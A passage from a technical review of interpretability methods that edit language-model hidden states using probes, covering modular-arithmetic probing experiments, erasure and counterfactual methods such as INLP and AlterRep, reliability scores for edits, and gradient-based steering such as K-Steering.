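| Sum and difference | $a+b = 27$ and $a-b = 13$ | 27 × 13 = 351, remainder 12 |

Suppose an edit changes $a^2$ from 61 to 100, the square of 10. If the model works with squares and the edit is precise, the model should add 100 and 64 and answer 51. If it doesn't use what the probe detects, it should still answer 12. Any other answer means the edit did something unintended. The LSTM test couldn't produce this third outcome because it offered a choice between only two verb forms.

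### The probe changes but the answer is wrong

Lepori and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes on the hidden state after the attention block, at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Both predicted $a^2$ and $-b^2$ almost perfectly but $a+b$ and $a-b$ very poorly. The researchers then used each probe to make gradient edits.

| | $a^2$ | $-b^2$ | $a+b$ | $a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
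| Probe changed, linear | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe changed, nonlinear | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Right new answer, linear | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Right new answer, nonlinear | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The edits of $a^2$ and $-b^2$ did no better than random guessing, which would be right 0.9% of the time with 113 possible answers. The linear probe failed as badly as the nonlinear one, so the nonlinear probe's flexibility can't fully explain the failures.

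The linear probes for $a+b$ and $a-b$ had not learned to detect those variables, yet gradient descent changed their predictions to the target value every time. Changing a probe's prediction therefore doesn't show that the probe had learned to detect the variable. The predictions of the nonlinear probes for the same two variables almost never changed, and the paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps these probes had learned to give the same output for every hidden state, in which case their gradient would be zero and gradient descent would leave the state unchanged.

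For this model, the paper reports how often the edits changed the answer to 51 in cases like the example, but not how often the answer stayed at 12. On its own, the result could mean that the model doesn't use squares, or that the edits ruined the hidden state.

### Evidence that the model uses squares

Swaps are the closest comparison to the gradient edits because the researchers scored both by the same standard. To make the swaps, they used distributed alignment search, which learns which part of a hidden state to copy from one input to another. After the attention block, copying the part for $a^2$ gave the right new answer in 98% of cases, compared with 99% for $-b^2$ and 1% for either $a+b$ or $a-b$. So the model can produce 51 from some hidden state at this point, but the gradient edit doesn't find such a state.

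The search had an advantage over a gradient edit because it was trained on the answers it was supposed to produce, while a gradient edit is guided only by the probe. Liu and Chen also showed that this kind of training can succeed through pathways that a model doesn't normally use. That explanation is less likely here because the same search failed for $a+b$ and $a-b$, so it could not make the model give whatever answer it was trained to produce.

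A swap also can't distinguish $a^2$ from $a$. If the MLP block did the squaring afterwards, copying anything that identifies the number 10 would lead to 51. The ordinary probes have the same weakness, because a probe that can identify $a$ can learn which square goes with it. In a related model trained on $a^2 + b$, linear and nonlinear probes predicted $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, although that model doesn't need $b^2$.

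Circuit probing, the method Lepori and colleagues introduce, deals with this better. It looks for a variable in the model's weights instead of training a classifier on its hidden states. The weights stay frozen, and the method learns a mask $m$ that switches each neuron in a block on or off, so as to minimise

$$L_{\text{cluster}}(m) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

The first term is low when the block's outputs point in similar directions for inputs with the same value of the variable, and in different directions for inputs with different values. The second term penalizes the number of neurons left on. The switches can be partly on during training but gradually become fully on or off, and the neurons left on form the circuit.

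To check a circuit, the researchers store one output vector for each value of the variable and classify new inputs by the nearest stored vector. Modulo 113, the numbers 2 and 111 both have the square 4. If a circuit only passed on the identity of $a$, only one of them would be classified correctly, so the circuit would score about 50%. The circuits for $a^2$ and $-b^2$ in the attention block scored close to 100%. In the model trained on $a^2 + b$, the circuit for the useless $b^2$ scored 54.9%, so the method can give a negative result where ordinary probes don't.

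Circuit probing then switches the circuit off to see whether the model needs it. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0.8% without the circuit for $a^2$ and to 0.9% without the one for $-b^2$. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each circuit held about 53% of the parameters, and removing a random half might do as much harm. The researchers ran that control only in GPT-2, where they looked for a circuit that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural. Removing the circuit they found in layer 6 made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while removing equally large random sets of neurons did not. In the arithmetic model, the circuits for $a+b$ and $a-b$ were empty, so removing them left accuracy at 100%.

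Two other tests support the same conclusion. The researchers trained the finished model further, separately on $a^2$ alone and on $a+b$. It learned $a^2$ faster than a model starting from random weights, but learned $a+b$ more slowly. Erasing the squares with a method called LEACE gave weaker support.

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained similar one-layer models modulo 97. A model trained from scratch could learn $a^2 - b^2$ from 30% of the pairs, but a model given frozen parts from models trained on addition or subtraction needed 40 to 70%. This is consistent with the model not using sums and differences, although frozen parts also made many other formulas harder to learn. Furuta and colleagues did not work out the exact algorithm.

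The evidence for squares is strong, mainly because of the swaps and the nearest-vector test, so the failed edits are a false negative.

### Editing a number the task ignores

A second experiment gives a better idea of what went wrong. This model receives a task label and three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Task 1 depends on $a$ modulo 29 and $b$ modulo 31, and task 2 depends on $a$ modulo 29 and $c$ modulo 23. If the numbers are 40, 50 and 60, task 1 depends only on the remainders 11 and 19, not on the 60.

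Nonlinear probes could recover a variable based on the ignored number, but linear probes and circuit probing did not detect it. Lepori and colleagues used this variable as a control. Editing it should change the nonlinear probe's prediction but not the model's answer. Editing a variable that the task does use should change the answer to one particular value.

| Edited variable | What the answer should do | Answers unchanged, task 1 | Answers unchanged, task 2 |
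|---|---|---|---|
| Used only in this task | Change | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Used in both tasks | Change | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Not used in this task | Stay the same | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The edits always changed the probe's prediction, and they changed nearly all of the answers whether or not the task used the edited variable. When the task did use the variable, the new answer was correct in only 2.1 to 3.0% of cases.

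About 98% of the answers changed, so the edits must have altered something that the later computation depends on. The answers would have stayed the same if the probe had found something the model doesn't use, or if it had read an unused copy, which is how Tucker and colleagues explained the false negatives in BERT. The model isn't too fragile for interventions in general, because swapping the relevant variables after the attention block succeeded in 93 or 94% of cases.

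This control is cleaner than editing $b^2$ in the model for $a^2 + b$ would have been, because Task 1 doesn't need $c$ in any form. The model for $a^2 + b$ needs $b$, so editing $b^2$ could harm performance by disturbing the hidden state's information about $b$.

The results don't show what kind of damage the edits did. The edits may have pushed the states so far off-distribution that they no longer encoded any numbers. Or an edit of $c$ may also have changed $a$ to another valid number, so that the model correctly answered a different problem. Separately trained probes, like those Canby and colleagues use to judge edits, could help distinguish these cases, but Lepori and colleagues report no such check.

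### Adversarial examples or damaged states?

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the edited states act as adversarial examples for the probe and that the edits make the hidden state unusable by the model. These claims don't fit together well, because a purely adversarial edit would change nothing the model uses, so the model would keep its old answer.

That could have happened in the first experiment, where the share of unchanged answers is missing. It did not happen in the second, where almost all the old answers disappeared, so "damaged" is the better description there. As with adversarial examples, though, the probe's new prediction is a poor guide to how the model uses the edited state.

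Tucker and colleagues distinguished their BERT edits from attacks on images because the edits aim for valid readings. The arithmetic edits presumably aimed for possible values too, at least in the two-task model, but they still failed.

Other research on modular arithmetic suggests one way an edit could corrupt a model's representation of a number, though Lepori and colleagues did not test it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a one-layer transformer that performs modular addition using cosines and sines at five key frequencies. These work somewhat like five dials whose hands turn at different speeds. Each number puts the hands in a particular combination of positions, but an edit could produce a combination that matches no number.

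Take numbers modulo 12 and just two dials. The number $n$ turns the first hand to $30n$ degrees and the second to $150n$ degrees. With the hands at $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, suppose the later layers score each possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos(\theta_1 - 30c) + \cos(\theta_2 - 150c)$$

and choose the highest. For the number 0 both hands are at 0 degrees, and the answer 0 wins with a score of 2. A probe might look only at the first dial, since that is enough to identify the number. To change 0 to 6, the edit then turns the first hand to 180 degrees and leaves the second at 0. The probe now predicts 6. But the answers 0 and 6 both score 0, while 5 and 7 both score about 1.73, so the model gives an answer that is neither the old one nor the intended one.

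This is also a kind of redundancy, except that the model combines the two copies instead of using only one, so training the probe with dropout might help. But conflicts between copies can't fully explain the harm, because editing the number the model ignores did just as much harm, and the model has no reason to combine copies of that number.

### Differences from the BERT experiments

The settings also differed from those in the BERT study in ways that could matter, and the paper reports no tests that vary them one at a time. The learning rate for the edits was 0.1, a thousand times the rate used for BERT. If the optimiser was again Adam, ten updates could move each number in the hidden state by about 1. The paper doesn't give the typical size of these numbers, so we can't tell whether that is a large change. Neither paper mentions a limit on the total change, but the much smaller steps in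 the BERT study were less likely to overshoot.

A simple check would be to record the model's answer after every update. If the answer in the earlier example went from 12 to 51 and then to something else, the edit had gone too far. If it never reached 51, the direction was wrong from the start. Random changes of the same size would show whether size alone was enough to ruin the answers.

The choice of target values may have added to the problem in the first experiment. Only 57 of the 113 possible remainders are squares, and the paper doesn't say whether the edits of $a^2$ aimed only for those. No input could give $a^2$ the value 3, for instance, so the model would never have had to process a state that encodes it.

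The arithmetic test is also harder to pass. In BERT, an edit only had to shift some probability reliably from one group of words to another. Here the probe has to pick one value out of many, and the model's top answer has to be exactly right. An edit that raised the probability of 51 from 0.1% to 5% would fail here, though a shift of that size could have counted as a success in BERT. Gradient edits can pass a strict test, as they usually did in Othello, but each of those edits changed one square with only three possible states, and the researchers repeated it over several layers.

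## Measuring whether an edit is complete and selective

The failed arithmetic edits always changed the probe's prediction, but the experiments didn't show what else the edits changed. Other researchers have tried to measure both an edit's completeness, which is how fully it changes the target property, and its selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. The two tend to conflict, because a larger edit is more likely to change the target property but also more likely to change others.

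### Limiting the size of an edit

In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) allowed no number in the hidden state to change by more than $\epsilon$, a limit that Tucker and colleagues did not set. Davies and colleagues adapted the idea from Kos, Fischer and Song, who edited an image generator's hidden state until a probe assigned it to a different class of image. The generator then produced an image resembling that class.

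Their simplest edit is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$h' = h - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_h L(f(h), y)\big).$$

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient for each number in the hidden state, so every number with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\epsilon$, even if the probe hardly uses it. For a linear probe with weights (2, 0.01), an ordinary gradient step moves the first number 200 times as far as the second, but FGSM moves both the same distance. This could make FGSM's edits less selective.

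Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$h_{t+1} = \Pi\big(h_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{h_t} L(f(h_t), y))\big).$$

If a number has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the limit. Davies and colleagues used 40 steps of size $\epsilon/10$. Their paper prints a plus sign in both formulas, but a minus sign is needed to lower the loss for the target value.

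With a linear probe for a yes-or-no property, FGSM and PGD reach the same state because the signs of the gradient never change. With a nonlinear probe, they can differ. For example, if the earlier probe $\sigma(z_1 z_2)$ is used with a starting state of $(-1, 0.5)$ and $\epsilon = 1$, FGSM moves to $(0, -0.5)$, where the probe outputs 0.5. PGD starts decreasing $z_1$ once $z_2$ becomes negative, and ends at $(-2, -0.5)$, where the probe outputs 0.73.

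Davies and colleagues used these edits to study BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on prompts such as "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", where the answer is "device". The prompts cover 14 relations between words, including "is a", "part of" and "made of". For each relation, they trained a probe to predict whether the relation holds between the gap and a candidate word. They edited the final-layer hidden state at the gap so that the probe no longer detected the relation. The model predicts the word from this state alone, so it can't restore the relation from other tokens.

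The competence score measures how closely a model's answers follow the pattern expected of a competent model, averaged over edits to 14 relations. On a "part of" prompt, for example, a competent model should change its answer after an edit to the "part of" relation and keep it after an edit to any of the other 13. BERT scored 0.38 and RoBERTa 0.33, although both were about 31% accurate on the prompts.

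Their baseline is a model whose predictions always change, which would score 1/14, or 0.07. A model whose predictions never changed would score 13/14, or 0.93, so the score depends mostly on how many predictions stay the same after the 13 irrelevant edits. BERT's score of 0.38 implies that these edits changed between 59% and 67% of its top predictions on average. Davies and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on irrelevant associations between words. But edits that damaged other information in the hidden state would also lower the score.

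They knew about this danger and chose $\epsilon = 0.1$ as a compromise. At 0.3, even random changes did considerable damage, while smaller limits changed predictions for only a few prompts. However, the score can't show how much of the effect at 0.1 was damage, and finding out requires measuring the edited state itself.

### Erasing a property with linear methods

Several other methods use linear probes to erase a property. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear probe and removes the component of every hidden state along the probe's weights $w$:

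$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

One round is usually not enough, because a new probe can often still predict the property from another direction. In the earlier example with two copies of a parse, the first round might remove only one copy. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the projected states, removes its direction, and repeats until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common value.

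Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied INLP to BERT and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for masked words, in per cent.

| Erased property | Directions removed | Accuracy before | After random removal | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
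| Part of speech | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of name | 95 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

Erasing part of speech did far more harm than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses something in those directions. The result for grammatical role doesn't provide similar evidence, because removing random directions was just as harmful and the nominal 820 directions removed exceed the hidden state's 768 dimensions.

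To test selectivity, Elazar and colleagues restored the erased property as an extra input and trained the model's output layer to use it. For part of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, which they take as a sign that little else was missing. But this is higher than the original 57.0%, because the extra input also adds information about the missing word that the model didn't have before, and that gain could hide some loss of other information. For grammatical role, accuracy recovered only to 20.5%, so the erasure had clearly removed much more than its target.

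The erasure was also incomplete in some layers. When they used sentences without a masked word and erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. INLP removes only what a linear probe can detect, so BERT's later layers may have recovered part of speech from a nonlinear encoding.

Later methods try to remove less. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on averages removed gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the rest of the space less. RLACE, which Canby and colleagues also tested, searches for the whole projection at once by pitting it against a classifier:

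$$\min_\theta \max_P \sum_n \ell(y_n, \theta^\top P h_n).$$

Training adjusts the classifier's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss $\ell$ and the projection $P$, which may remove only a fixed number of directions, to raise it. LEACE, introduced by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, replaces this search with a formula that makes the average hidden state the same for every value of the property while changing the states as little as possible. No linear classifier can then predict the property better than one that ignores the hidden state.

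A gradient edit can also erase a property if its target is an undecided probe. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log p - \log(1-p)\big)^2,$$

which is zero when the probe's probability $p$ is 0.5. With a linear probe and the right step size, one gradient step is exactly the INLP projection. With a nonlinear probe, the direction depends on the hidden state, so the method can also erase properties that a linear probe would miss.

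### Moving a state across the boundary

AlterRep uses INLP's directions to give a property another value instead of erasing it. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, split the hidden state into a part $h^N$ that INLP would keep and the components along the directions $w$ that it would remove. If each $w$ has length 1, their formula is equivalent to

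$$h^{+} = h^N + \alpha \sum_w |w \cdot h|\,w, \qquad h^{-} = h^N - \alpha \sum_w |w \cdot h|\,w.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, AlterRep reflects a component on the wrong side of its probe's boundary across that boundary and leaves a component on the right side unchanged. Larger values of $\alpha$ stretch both. For the state $(-1, 0.5)$ and the direction $(1, 0)$, INLP gives $(0, 0.5)$, AlterRep with $\alpha = 1$ gives $(1, 0.5)$, and AlterRep with $\alpha = 4$ gives $(4, 0.5)$. AlterRep guarantees that every INLP probe will predict the new value, but this guarantee covers only those linear probes. A gradient edit has no such guarantee.

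Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose a verb. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the blank is outside the clause "the officers love", so the verb should agree with "skater". If an edit makes BERT treat the blank as part of the clause, "are" should become more likely, because "officers" is the subject of that clause. They trained the probes on past-tense sentences, whose verbs don't show number, so that the edit would be unlikely to change number directly.

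In layers 5 to 8 of the standard 12-layer BERT, the edit had the predicted effect on verb probabilities. At layer 7, the wrong verb's average share of the probability rose by 14 percentage points, from about 8%. The opposite edit lowered it by at most 2 points overall, but by up to 16 points in sentences where BERT originally preferred the wrong verb. Probes detected the boundaries with over 90% accuracy in every layer after the input embeddings, including layers where the edit didn't have the predicted effect.

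The controls were fairly strong. Edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, and edits along random directions didn't produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well. But at $\alpha = 8$, errors rose somewhat even in the control sentences, perhaps because the edited states were too unlike the originals.

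After the edit at layer 7, BERT still gave most of the probability to the right verb. BERT may rely only partly on clause boundaries, or the edit may have only partly changed how BERT represents them. We can't tell which from the verb probabilities alone.

### Scoring an edit with separate probes

Canby and colleagues measure the edited state with validation probes. They never train these probes on edited states, and they use different sentences from those used to train the probes that guide the edits. One validation probe predicts the target property, and another predicts a property that the edit should leave unchanged.

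For an edit to a new value, completeness is

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*),$$

where $\hat P$ is the validation probe's prediction after the edit and $P^*$ is the ideal prediction, which gives the target value a probability of 1. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In this case, completeness is simply the probability that the validation probe gives to the target value.

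For erasure, the ideal prediction gives all $k$ values of the property the same probability. The distance from this ideal can't reach 1, so they rescale it:

$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, P^*).$$

Selectivity compares the other validation probe's predictions before and after the edit, $Q$ and $\hat Q$:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat Q, Q)}{1 - \min Q}.$$

The denominator is the largest change possible, which would move all the probability to the value that was least likely before. They average both scores over the test sentences and combine the averages into a reliability score, the harmonic mean:

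$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

Suppose we edit the hidden states to make the subject of "The boy with the keys ___ the door" plural, and the validation probe then assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the other probe's probabilities for "keys" change from 0.8 plural and 0.2 singular to 0.4 and 0.6, the distance is 0.4 and the largest possible change is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Reliability, the harmonic mean of the two scores, is 0.9/1.4 = 0.64, a little below their average of 0.70. The harmonic mean mainly penalises edits that score very low on one measure. An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is close to zero if its completeness is.

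They tested six methods on the masked verb's hidden state in BERT, using about 305,000 Wikipedia sentences. The target property was the subject's number, and the control property was the number of a distracting noun just before the verb, like "keys", although 83% of the sentences had no such noun. They balanced the validation probes' training data to make the two properties independent, because the nouns often agree in number. They left this correlation in the data for the probes that guide the edits, since researchers can't always remove it in practice. In the final layer, the validation probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% for the distracting noun.

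### Results by method and layer

Each method has a setting that controls the strength of its edits, such as $\epsilon$, $\alpha$ or the number of directions removed. The table shows each method's final-layer scores at the setting with the highest reliability. AutoAttack combines several existing attack algorithms.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
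| AlterRep | Linear, new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient, new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient, new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient, new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits were generally more complete and less selective. The gradient edits could also reach almost perfect completeness, but only by disturbing the control property even more.

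All three gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12. The best results overall came from FGSM and PGD at layer 4. No method was reliable in every layer, and the two erasure methods were the least reliable in nearly all of them.

Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number more linearly in its later layers. The output layer can only use the final hidden state linearly, so information about the verb has to be in linear form by then, but it needn't be in earlier layers. Where a linear edit is enough, a nonlinear probe's extra flexibility may just give the edit more ways to cause damage. This explanation is reasonable, but AlterRep and the gradient edits also differ in how they limit the size of an edit, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of linearity.

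In the final layer, more reliable edits usually had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. AlterRep lowered BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero at most settings. Random damage would have left BERT right about half the time, so AlterRep must have systematically reversed the choice. Gradient edits could have as large an effect, but only when they were larger than the most reliable size. Completeness explained most of the relationship between reliability and accuracy, so the results provide less evidence about whether selectivity matters.

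The harmonic mean gives both scores equal weight, but completeness matters more than selectivity when an edit doesn't change the model's output, and less when it does. FGSM's final-layer edits would therefore support a negative result better than a positive one.

Davies and Khakzar point out that when edits to two different properties change the output in the same way, the experiment can't show which property is the right explanation. This problem remains even if both edits score perfectly on completeness and selectivity.

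### Why erasure scores so badly

AlterRep and INLP used the same linear probes here, but AlterRep's completeness was 1.00 and INLP's was 0.33. Canby and colleagues attribute INLP's lower score to the idea of erasure itself. "The boy with the keys" can be made plural, but English has no version of it in which the subject has no grammatical number. The validation probe was therefore not trained on states like the one erasure is supposed to produce, and may not assign equal probabilities to singular and plural when given one.

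The scoring may exaggerate the problem. Completeness for erasure is high only if the validation probe's output is close to 0.5, whereas an edit to a new value succeeds anywhere well past the boundary. A score of 0.33 means the probe still gave one of the two numbers a probability of about 0.83 on average, but doesn't show whether this was the original number. AlterRep's best setting was $\alpha = 0.1$. If the researchers' code follows the original formula, this edit nearly erases the components along the probes' directions and shifts the state only slightly towards the new value. The validation probe would then be very sensitive to small differences near the boundary, and few erased states would produce an output close to 0.5.

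Unequal class sizes could also lower the score. About 70% of the subjects were singular, and the balanced training data kept this share. A validation probe might therefore give singular a probability of 0.7 for a state with no information about number, and perfect erasure would then score only 0.6. Nothing in the probe's training teaches it to give equal probabilities when information is missing, although the researchers argue that these are the right ideal because the probe should decode what BERT represents rather than guess the most likely answer.

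INLP's score is still well below 0.6, so something else causes at least some of the problem. INLP and RLACE scored higher on completeness when the validation probes were linear, which suggests that some nonlinear information about number remained. Erasure is still useful for other purposes, such as preventing a new classifier from detecting gender, because that classifier trains on the erased states and can learn what they look like without the missing information.

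### Can an edit fool the validation probe?

The probe that guides a gradient edit and the probe that validates it could both rely on the same shortcut, because both are small neural networks trained on the same kind of hidden states with the same labels. Training them on separate data keeps quirks specific to the first probe from affecting the validation, but it doesn't protect against quirks that both probes have learned.

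Completeness would then be too high, which may have happened with FGSM. At its most reliable setting, FGSM had a completeness of 0.89 but changed BERT's choice of verb less than AlterRep did, and it matched AlterRep only when the edit was larger. The edits may have affected the validation probe more than they affected BERT's output layer. But FGSM's completeness was also lower than AlterRep's, which could explain some of the difference.

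An off-distribution edited state can make the selectivity score too low, because the control probe may give a different answer even though the information about the distracting noun is intact. The score will be too high if the edit damages something that no probe measures, such as tense.

Canby and colleagues repeated their tests with linear validation probes and found the same ranking of methods in each layer, although AlterRep's lead in the later layers was smaller. The ranking is therefore not due to one probe design, but it could still reflect a weakness that both designs share.

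The researchers could usefully score real hidden states in the same way, treating the state from "The boys with the keys ___ the door" as an edited version of the state from "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The score would show how a realistic change from singular to plural affects the validation probes' outputs. They could also score random edits of the same size as the gradient edits, to see how much selectivity falls when an edit has no target.

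*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* avoids edited states altogether.

This 2025 study edits one learned feature, such as a feature for present tense, while a model translates a sentence. It then runs the model on the finished translation without the edit and applies the probes to the resulting hidden states. The edit succeeds if the probe for the target property changes its prediction, and is selective if no other probe does. The probes are applied only to hidden states from ordinary text, so off-distribution states can't distort their predictions. The edits were generally selective by this standard. However, this approach can't distinguish a failed edit from an edit to a property the model doesn't use, because the translation would stay the same in both cases.

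### Do the scores generalise?

The BERT results come from one model and one grammatical task, with one target property and one control property, each with two values. In the arithmetic experiments, an edit targets one of 113 remainders, so it can produce many more wrong values. A hidden state also contains far more than one other property worth protecting. The formulas extend to more values and properties, but the ranking of the methods may change.

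*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scores to two models that predict the next word, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, editing only the final layer. The table compares reliability on the subject-number test with the earlier BERT results.

| Method | BERT | Llama-3-8B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
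| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Edit based on the output | not tested | 0.87 | 0.89 |

AlterRep was again more reliable than the gradient edits in Llama, but less reliable in Pythia, where its selectivity was only 0.32. So the advantage of linear edits in the final layer doesn't hold for every model. The paper also gives a second PGD score for Pythia, 0.47, but all three numbers in that row match those for Llama, so the row is probably a copying error.

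This comparison is less careful than the one in the BERT study. Khorasani and colleagues list only three values of $\epsilon$, from 0.5 to 10, while the BERT study tried 29 values between 0.005 and 5. The gradient edits might have scored better with finer tuning.

Their own method makes the edit without a probe, by following the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for two words, such as "are" and "is". In the final layer, this gradient is the difference between the two words' output vectors, so the edit pushes the state towards "are" and away from "is". The edit also changes the grammatical number that the validation probes detect, with little effect on the control property.

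An edit can be highly reliable without being informative. An edit designed to produce "are" can't test whether the model uses the subject's number to choose "are", because the verb would change either way. A probe-based edit can test this because its target doesn't specify which word the model should produce.

They also used sentences from CausalGym, a collection of grammatical tests, and many of the selectivity scores on these sentences are exactly 1. In the gender test, which includes prompts like "John walked because", all four methods score 1 in both models. The control property in this test is the type of the most recent preposition, but such prompts may not contain a preposition. If the control property never varies, its probe can learn to give the same answer for every state, and the selectivity score can't measure damage.

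## Steering larger language models with a probe's gradient

Researchers who steer a model want to change its tone, topic or honesty, and they judge an edit by the text it produces. An edit that pushes a hidden state directly towards the word "are" makes the model write "are", so it is enough for steering even though it can't test whether the model uses grammatical number.

Gradient-based steering is older than the BERT experiments. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used a classifier's gradient to change what GPT-2's attention had stored about earlier tokens, three to ten times before each new token. They warn that these changes soon lead to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", so they added a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities away from the original ones. Human raters found the intended sentiment in 40% of edited texts and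 19% of unedited ones, but average fluency fell from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5. Using the classifier only to pick the best of several unedited texts worked about as well (42%) without hurting fluency. With both methods combined, raters found the intended sentiment in 74% of texts.

### How K-Steering works

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, introduced K-Steering, which uses one classifier to steer towards several attributes at once, such as a tone that is both expert and cautious. The classifier has two hidden layers of 256 units and gives each attribute $c$ a raw score $g_c(h)$. It learns from hidden states at the last token of its training texts. With $T^+$ for the attributes to add and $T^-$ for those to avoid, the loss is

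$$L(h) = -\operatorname*{mean}_{c \in T^+} g_c(h) + \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in T^-} g_c(h).$$

Each update is $h \leftarrow h - \alpha\gamma^k\,\nabla_h L(h)$, where $k$ counts the updates so far and $\gamma$ makes later steps smaller. Unlike a logistic loss, this loss doesn't level off once the classifier is confident, so the strength $\alpha$ and the number of steps determine how far the state moves.

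K-Steering edits every position in the text, although its classifier was trained only on last-token states. Oozeer and colleagues average the loss over all positions and suggest that this takes the whole text into account. But the classifier scores each state separately, so the direction of the edit at one position doesn't depend on the states at other positions.

### Why a gradient might combine attributes better

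The main alternative they tested is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a fixed vector, the average difference between hidden states with and without an attribute. They combine attributes by averaging the vectors, but vectors that point in partly opposite directions partly cancel. A fixed vector also works badly if the model encodes one attribute differently depending on another.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Attribute A has the score $z_1$, and attribute B has the score $z_1 z_2$. States with B include (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and states without it include (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so CAA gives no vector for B, but the gradient does give a direction. The table shows K-Steering towards both attributes from (−1, 0.5), with a constant step size of 1.

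| Updates so far | State | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1.00, 0.50) | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 | (−0.25, 0.00) | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 | (0.25, −0.13) | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| 3 | (0.69, 0.00) | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 4 | (1.19, 0.34) | 1.19 | 0.41 |

While $z_1$ is negative, the updates lower $z_2$. Once $z_1$ is positive, they raise it, and after four updates both scores are positive.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so one K-Steering step towards two attributes also averages two directions. Unlike CAA's directions, these depend on the current hidden state, but a single step still can't account for how moving towards one attribute changes the best way to reach the other. The main K-Steering results use only one step, at one layer.

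### What K-Steering achieved

Oozeer and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on two sets of questions they generated with GPT-4o-mini. The first set, ToneBank, has six tones, such as casual and expert, and the second, DebateMix, has ten debating styles, such as arguing by analogy. For each method and combination of targets, they searched for the largest steering strength at which GPT-4o-mini still rated the text as coherent.

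They measured success with another classifier, trained on the model's final layer. The table shows how much steering raised the average probability this classifier gave to the targets.

| Targets | Method | ToneBank, OLMo | ToneBank, Llama | ToneBank, Mistral | DebateMix, OLMo | DebateMix, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAA | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
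| 2 | CAA | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | CAA | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

K-Steering did better in every comparison except two tones on Mistral, although the paper's text reports a win there too. A third method, which finds steering vectors without labels, never beat K-Steering.

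The gains shrink with more target tones, but so does the largest possible gain, because the classifier's probabilities add up to 1. For three targets, the average probability starts at 0.17 over all combinations of the six tones and can't exceed 0.33. OLMo's gain of 0.09 with three targets is about half of what was possible, compared with 0.37 out of 0.83 for one.

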